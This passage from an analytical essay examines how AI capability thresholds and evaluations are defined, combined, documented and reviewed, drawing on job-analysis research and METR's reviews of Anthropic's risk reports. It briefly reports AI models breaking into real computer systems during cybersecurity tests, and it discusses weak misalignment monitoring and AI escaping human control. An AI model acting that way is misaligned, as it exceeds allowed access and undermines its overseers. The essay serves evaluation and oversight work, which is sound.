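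The last of these, the meaning of "expect", could matter most. One rater might take it to mean more likely than not within six months, and another might count a doubling that is probably three years away. They could agree on every fact and forecast and still reach opposite verdicts. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

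Changes to the threshold's wording suggest that these difficulties are real. Readers of the February 2026 version could not tell whether it meant doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified it in April. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress is steady but would have been much slower without AI, since the trend might simply continue. In the policy's record of changes, it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." It had also said in February that ruling out an older threshold for AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like."

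METR has acted somewhat like a second rater. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

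The two raters leaned the same way but differed in how firmly they ruled out the alternative. More precise wording would not remove all of that difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. When the measurement is this uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. The one-point gap in the example of the third Angoff rater, where the applicant had 28 right answers and the cut score was 29, means little for much the same reason.

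Expected acceleration is worth counting because benchmarks show faster progress only after the faster research has taken place, so a company that waits for them will act late. The burden of acting early is also relatively small. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more ambitious security research, fuller logs of its AI development and, if it redacts its risk report heavily, an outside review, but does not by itself require the company to stop training models.

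The drawback is that outsiders can't check the determination. METR could examine past acceleration in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Anthropic could state its expectation as a probability with a date, such as a 60 percent chance that a named index will rise at twice its baseline rate over the next twelve months. Readers could then compare the forecast with what happened, and two raters would at least be judging the same claim.

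### Two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds use known weapons. The higher threshold covers models that can do the work of a leading specialist on new weapons.

The lower threshold is vague mainly because of the word "significantly." Even if a larger trial confirmed Hong and colleagues' uncertain estimate that models multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.4, one rater could call that significant and another could insist on a doubling. Raters also need to know the starting chance, because a rise from one in a million to two in a million is a doubling too. They could disagree about which weapons have the required "serious potential for catastrophic damages." The current wording is narrower than that of an earlier Anthropic policy, which had no such condition and also covered nuclear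 and radiological weapons.

The higher threshold gives raters more detail, because its footnotes describe the harm, the team and the number of suitable specialists. An earlier threshold, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Replacing a specialist is a better standard than substantial uplift, because it suggests a comparison that evaluators could run. They could give some teams a specialist and others a model, set them all a harmless task of similar difficulty, and see whether the teams with the model do as well.

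But the team must be able to carry out the work from beginning to end, "including, as relevant," design, testing, formulation and dissemination. Raters trained on the same text could easily disagree about a model that matches the specialist at the first three and is useless at the fourth. A strict rater would say it hasn't replaced the specialist, while another might decide that dissemination isn't relevant because a well-funded team could manage it by itself.

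Anthropic could measure how often that happens without revealing anything dangerous. It could write twenty short descriptions of imaginary models and test results, including a few close to a threshold, and ask trained experts to apply the thresholds separately. If kappa was low, the company could use the cases the experts disagreed on to identify which phrases to rewrite. It could then publish the agreement figure and keep the descriptions private.

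### How capabilities combine

The model that is useless at one stage raises a more general problem. An evaluator who has separate scores for several capabilities needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can matter more than the scores. Suppose a system has level 9 in one capability and level 1 in another, and both are equally important:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 + 1) / 2 | 5 |
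| Geometric mean | √(9 × 1) | 3 |
| Minimum | The lower of 9 and 1 | 1 |

Work psychologists call the first rule compensatory, because a strength makes up for a weakness. With the minimum, it can't. The geometric mean is in between, and Prunty and colleagues use it for their suitability scores. All three are cases of one formula, the weighted power mean:

combined score = (w₁ × level₁^p + w₂ × level₂^p)^(1/p)

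The weights add up to 1. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean. As p becomes more and more negative, the result approaches the minimum.

To estimate a system's capabilities from its answers, Prunty and colleagues use another rule that moves between averaging and the weakest link. They first calculate a margin for each capability that a question requires, which is the system's level minus the level demanded. They then combine the margins with a soft minimum:

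combined margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much the weakest capability matters. With margins of 9 and 1, the results are:

| τ | Combined margin |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1.35 |
| Very large | 1.00 |

Prunty and colleagues tried five values of τ on simulated systems and chose 1, at which the weakest capability already has most of the influence. With plain averaging, the correlation between true and estimated levels was .61 for the capability estimated least accurately. It rose to .76 when τ was 1 and fell to .72 when τ was 2. The simulations show which value makes capabilities easiest to estimate, but not how capabilities combine in real tasks, which the researchers leave to future work.

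Their two rules are also in some tension. When a system fails a benchmark question, the first rule mostly attributes the failure to its weakest relevant capability. When the same system is considered for a job, the second rule lets its strengths partly make up for that weakness. Prunty and colleagues regard the second rule as a decision for the user rather than a fact about the system, and suggest lowering p for activities that need competence in everything.

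The effect of a rule for combining scores also depends on the scale. Prunty and colleagues report capabilities as logarithms, and the average of those logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the original values. If a system's levels are 9 and 1 on the logarithmic scale, the geometric mean is 5 on that scale. The arithmetic mean of the original values is about 8.3 on the same scale, so the low level barely affects it. Evaluators who report an average therefore have to say whether they averaged the original values or their logarithms.

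### Jobs, deployments and attacks

Averaging scores suits a job made up of separate tasks whose results add up. If a clerk matches invoices very quickly and writes letters slowly, the office may still get as much done as it would with someone who is average at both. Averaging doesn't suit a job in which every task needs all the abilities being scored. A pilot's excellent navigation can't make up for being unable to land. Employers often set a minimum for each essential ability and then rank the people who pass by their average.

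That is probably also the best starting point for a company deploying an AI system. The company can set the minimums from the level each task requires and use the importance ratings as weights in the average. Where people or other software can partly cover a weakness, the geometric mean or a soft minimum with a low τ is more realistic than a fixed minimum. For example, a system that forgets appointments may be acceptable if a calendar program reminds it. If nothing catches the system's mistakes, its weakest capability should determine the overall score.

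An attack that fails when any step fails calls for the minimum, but evaluators should apply it to the attacker and the model together. Take the gang that wants to defraud pensioners by phone, and suppose that at each step it can rely on whichever is better, its own members or the model:

| Step | Gang alone | Model alone | Gang with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a convincing conversation | 2 | 9 | 9 |
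| Move the stolen money | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| **Weakest step** | **2** | **1** | **7** |

The model's minimum is 1, lower than the gang's, so an evaluator who looked only at the model would consider it harmless. Yet the model raises the gang from 2 to 7. Its average of 5 would also be misleading, because a model with level 5 in both skills would have the same average but raise the gang only to 5. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold is correctly based on what a team could do "using the model."

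If there are several ways to commit the fraud, the evaluator should find the weakest step in each and then take the highest of those results, since the gang will choose the easiest way. This can still overstate the danger when an attack has many steps and the gang can't retry a failed one. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 59 percent of the time.

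## How frameworks fail in use, and how to document, review and update them

A committee that receives a combined capability score usually did not choose the categories behind it, and the people who did may have left. Employers have the same problem once they base hiring, pay and promotion on a competency model. Psychologists and consultants have recorded several ways such models go wrong. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, but much comes from the experience of practitioners who build them.

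### Raters with something to gain

Job analysts often ask people to describe their own jobs, and people can make themselves seem capable by making their jobs sound demanding. To test whether this affects the results, Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, surveyed office clerks at a large public organization in one US state and analyzed 431 responses. The survey divided the clerks' work into 12 parts, with 4 to 13 statements in each. Half the clerks, chosen at random, saw the statements as tasks, such as "maintain appointment calendars", and the other half saw the same statements preceded by "ability to". The clerks marked the statements that applied to their job and then rated them.

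Those two extra words led clerks to claim more. In 11 of the 12 parts, they marked significantly more abilities than tasks. The average difference was 0.80 statements per part, about half a standard deviation. Morgeson and colleagues had also included 14 statements that no clerk should have marked, such as using a computer for "fundamental analysis", which did not exist at the organization. On average, clerks claimed one of these as a task and two as abilities.

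The survey asked what the job typically required, so clerks shouldn't have counted abilities they needed only occasionally, such as taking minutes when a colleague was ill. Such occasional needs also don't explain the responses to the planted statements. When 36 supervisors and 12 trained analysts rated the clerks' jobs, the wording made almost no difference. That comparison is weaker because it left out the planted statements and had so few raters that the chance of detecting a medium-sized difference was only 53 percent.

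The clerks had little reason to exaggerate, because they knew the organization only wanted to update its exams. Morgeson and colleagues expect more exaggeration when the results affect pay.

Averages can hide the inflation. Suppose one clerk marks three essential tasks and gives each the top importance rating of 3. A second clerk marks the same three items, worded as abilities, and also rates each 3, but she adds two marginal abilities that she rates 1. Her total is higher (11 against 9) but her average is lower (2.2 against 3), so an analyst who reports only averages would conclude that she claimed less than the first clerk.

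AI developers also rate their own models and have a stake in the results. A high score for general capability helps sell a model, while a high score for a dangerous capability can delay its release. In one system card, heavy users of a model reported a median twofold speed-up in their own work. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the card, started by wunan, didn't believe the figure, citing METR's finding that programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

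Wording can also matter in a developer's reports. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out most of the doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment of whether its models are misaligned. Such a review may catch gaps in the argument, but a favorable verdict is weak evidence that the assessment is correct.

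The clerks' experiment suggests some remedies. Evaluators can include raters who gain nothing from the result, and ask about specific tasks before asking about abilities. They can also plant decoys, for example by giving staff an older model's outputs under the new model's name and seeing whether the ratings go up.

### Lists that fit every job

Campion and colleagues report that the models most organizations use for similar positions overlap by about 80 percent. Consulting firms see this as evidence that some competencies matter everywhere. Overlap is reasonable for similar positions, since nurses do much the same work in any hospital, but it is more worrying when an employer's list for its nurses would also fit its accountants.

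Broad wording makes this more likely. Morgeson and colleagues combined the statements in each part of the clerks' work into one competency, which began with "demonstrate competence in". On average, clerks rated these competencies as more frequent and more important than the separate statements. When a competency combines ten activities, a rater can't skip the four that don't apply, so nearly every competency on such a list will seem relevant to nearly every job.

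The AI suitability scores from Prunty and colleagues may have this problem. Workers in six fields gave similar weights to the same few capabilities, and one system scored highest for all 18 activities. That system may have been the best for every activity, but a company choosing between systems for its warehouse and its call center would have learned nothing from the scores about how those two uses differ.

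An evaluator can test whether a list of capabilities distinguishes one use of AI from another before using it. Suppose a company has written capability requirements for six uses. It removes the names of the uses and asks managers who know the work to match each set of requirements to a use. Guessing would get one of the six right on average. If the managers do little better, the company needs narrower categories for whatever distinguishes the uses. It can keep the shared capabilities in a separate list, as Microsoft does with a few "foundational" competencies for every employee and additional ones for each profession.

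### Models without a record

Stetz and Chmielewski checked the tables of contents and indexes of several popular books on competency modeling and found little about documentation. In their experience, managers seldom ask for a technical report, and it is often the first thing cut when time is short. The people who built the model then move on, and within a few years nobody can explain why a competency is on the list.

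*Gulino v. Board of Education*, a long dispute over a licensing exam for teachers, shows how missing records can make an exam hard to defend. The first court found a "pervasive lack of documentation" but still accepted that the exam was related to the job. An appeal judge disagreed and sent the case back, writing that an employer without records carries a "heavy burden". In 2012 the lower court concluded that it couldn't tell whether the exam was job-related. Witnesses couldn't remember enough about how the developers had built it. There were no notes of what the developers had learned from their sources, no documents showing how they had used the experts' advice, and no list of the experts.

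Stetz and Chmielewski recommend writing both a short, jargon-free document for employees and managers and a technical report, which few people will read. The report covers the reasons for the project, the methods the team considered and rejected, the dates and participants of each meeting, how the team built and analyzed its surveys, and which earlier models it consulted. They advise listing the report as a separate deliverable in the project plan so that it isn't forgotten.

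Some AI developers now publish long reports. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It records changes to the company's thresholds and, for misalignment, sets out a list of limitations and a chain of numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one claim without rejecting the whole assessment. But even a long report may leave out evidence that readers need to check it. METR's review of the February report drew on non-public material from Anthropic, so other readers could not fully repeat the review.

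### What leaders want and what the work needs

Campion and colleagues advise competency modelers to begin with top executives, who control the budget and know most about where the company is heading. But the resulting list may describe the executives' hopes instead of what the jobs require. If the head of an insurance company wants "bold innovators" and most of the staff process claims, a hiring test for boldness could screen out the careful people the work needs. Nobody in this literature seems to have measured how often that happens, so there is less evidence that this problem is common than that inflated ratings are.

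Wording that comes from a particular executive is one warning sign, because a competency that disappears when its sponsor leaves was probably never a requirement of the job. Campion and colleagues observe that employees quickly adopt a senior executive's favorite expressions, and that these can become distinctly unpopular under the next executive.

A competency model can still include aspirations if its builders label them. Microsoft divided its leadership competencies into those that every job requires, those that statistically separated outstanding leaders from typical ones, and those the company expected to need in future but saw in few leaders of either kind. No study of current leaders could have supported the third group, but anyone using the model could see which competencies belonged to it.

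A capability taxonomy can reflect its sponsors in the same way. A developer that sells coding agents may write ten categories for programming and one for everything else, and a government may add a dangerous capability because ministers are worried about it. For each category, evaluators should ask which current task, or which step in a threat model, would fail without the capability. If they can't identify one, they can keep the category but label it as a hope or a worry, with a date by which they expect evidence.

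### Categories and tests that go out of date

The 1850 US census, the first to collect official data on occupations, listed 322 of them, including daguerreotypists and makers of saleratus, a kind of baking soda, according to Belanich and colleagues. Few lists become that outdated. Stetz and Chmielewski think that jobs change more slowly than most managers believe, and that managers ask for changes to a competency model almost as soon as it is finished. Campion and colleagues suggest updating a model at least every five years, or every year in a company that is growing or changing fast. Both views come from experience, and neither paper compares analyses of the same jobs over time.

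Microsoft had to update its leadership model after three years because its leaders had improved so much that the profile of an "outstanding" leader now described a typical one. The competencies were still relevant, but the standard was too low to identify the best leaders.

AI benchmarks go out of date in this way within months. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research were saturated by August 2026. METR says on its home page that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". METR's reviews of Anthropic's models went from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025 to Mythos 5 a year later, so even an annual update could miss a whole generation of models.

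A category can outlast its tests, however. For example, whether AI can automate AI research will still matter after every current test of it has saturated. So evaluators should check their tests with each new model and review the categories less often.

Scores on new tests are not comparable with scores on the old ones. METR's main test suite had 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more until January 2026, when METR increased the number to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a new model scores higher on a revised suite, the model may be better or the tasks may be easier. Evaluators can separate the two effects by running a few older models on both versions. They should also number the versions, since Stetz and Chmielewski warn that small changes soon add up to large-scale confusion.

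Some events should prompt a review even when none is scheduled. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic revised its past assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Boeing assigned a team from across its personnel functions to find signs that a review was needed, by building feedback into hiring and training that would show when a competency was out of date. An AI developer could give the same job to whoever investigates its incidents.

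### Letting outsiders check

An outside reviewer can deal with several of these failures at once, by having less to gain, asking for the missing records and noticing what has aged. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared its drafts with and without redactions. METR published three more reviews in the autumn of 2026, on very different terms:

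| | Misalignment, October 20 | Automated research in the August report, November 5 | Acceleration at Anthropic, November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Only the internal version of the August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact | Could redact | Could redact |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
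| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Risk low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their October review as "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

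For the November work, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

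The review with the least access had no redactions and the one with the most access had the most, which makes sense because a reviewer who sees little has little confidential information to reveal. Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because detailed evidence about what speeds up AI research might help a competitor speed up its own. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment on points where it mattered a great deal. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration on one index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data.

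METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of an ordinary redacted report don't learn this, so this level of disclosure is a good minimum for other reviews.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, containing a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

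In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more permanent arrangement. Six METR staff now have access much like an employee's, which Anthropic compares to the access of examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

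Giving up the veto improves on the terms of the October review. The comparison with banks is too favorable, though, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR needs Anthropic's agreement. A company that dislikes a report could choose not to renew. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so a blind spot in its methods could affect reviews of several companies. Having a second assessor examine the same questions would offer some protection.

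In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors check accounts against. This is a strong argument against treating a favorable review as a certificate, but less of an argument against reviews themselves, since METR could still find that the February report didn't support its conclusion. In that case, METR (2026) also published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

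### The case for a simple list that people use

All this takes time, and the result may be a document that nobody opens. Campion and colleagues would rather have "a simple and crude model that people will use" than a sophisticated one that people may ignore. They think involving many employees in building a model may do more to get it used than the model's quality does.

At the US State Department, supervisors must address all six main competencies in each foreign service officer's yearly appraisal, and promotion panels work from those appraisals. The department also used its competency model to revise its hiring process. A better model would have changed none of those decisions if it had gone unused. The State Department may be unusual, though. Belanich and colleagues found no organization that used competencies for all its personnel work, and some used them for hiring but little else.

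Wide use also spreads a competency model's mistakes. Boeing has used competency ratings to decide whom to lay off, which requires a more careful list than starting a conversation about training does. Stetz and Chmielewski accept that not every project needs the highest level of validation, and advise weighing the cost against the risk. Similarly, an AI developer can use a rough list to plan next month's tests but should not rely on one to release an AI model that might help with a cyberattack.

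Their advice to write two documents also removes much of the conflict between rigor and usability. A release committee won't read 186 pages for each decision, but it can read one page per category, as long as each entry cites the technical report that supports it.

### A one-page record for one category

This example covers the ability to find unknown flaws in software. The company and all the numbers are invented. The prediction entry is deliberately weak because a committee needs to see that the true correlation could be zero.

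| Entry | Finding unknown flaws in software |
|---|---|
| Version and owner | 3.1, December 2026; head of cyber evaluation |
| Covers | Finding an unpublished flaw in a working program, given its source code |
| Leaves out | Exploiting the flaw and moving through a network, which have their own categories |
| Reason for inclusion | Two of the three attacks in the threat model fail without it; seven of eight experts agreed |
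| Present need or forecast | Present need: attackers used such flaws in four recent break-ins |
| Experts and their interests | Three employees, who own shares in the company, and five outsiders, who do not |
| Agreement on task difficulty | Five outsiders rated independently; reliability .55 for one rater and .86 for their average |
| Test conditions | 40 private programs with one flaw each; standard security tools; ten attempts |
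| Result | 14 flaws on the first attempt (35%); 22 within ten attempts (55%) |
| Evidence that the name fits | Across 30 models, correlates .70 with another test of finding flaws and .50 with a test of moving through a network |
| Evidence that it predicts | Correlates .52 with confirmed flaws found at two software companies; only 12 models, so the true value could be anywhere from −.08 to .84 |
| Level for action | 45% within ten attempts, which is 15 points below the level the experts fear, to allow for error with only 40 programs |
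| Decision | Access for vetted security teams only |
| Dissent and gaps | One expert thinks that attackers rarely need new flaws; no test yet without source code |
| Withheld from the public | The programs and details of the threat model; an outside reviewer saw both, and the company redacted one paragraph of the review |
| Last change | Replaced 15 programs that most models had solved; ran three older models on both versions |
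| Next review | June 2027, or sooner if a model finds 36 of the 40 flaws, a safeguard fails or an incident reveals a new kind of attack |
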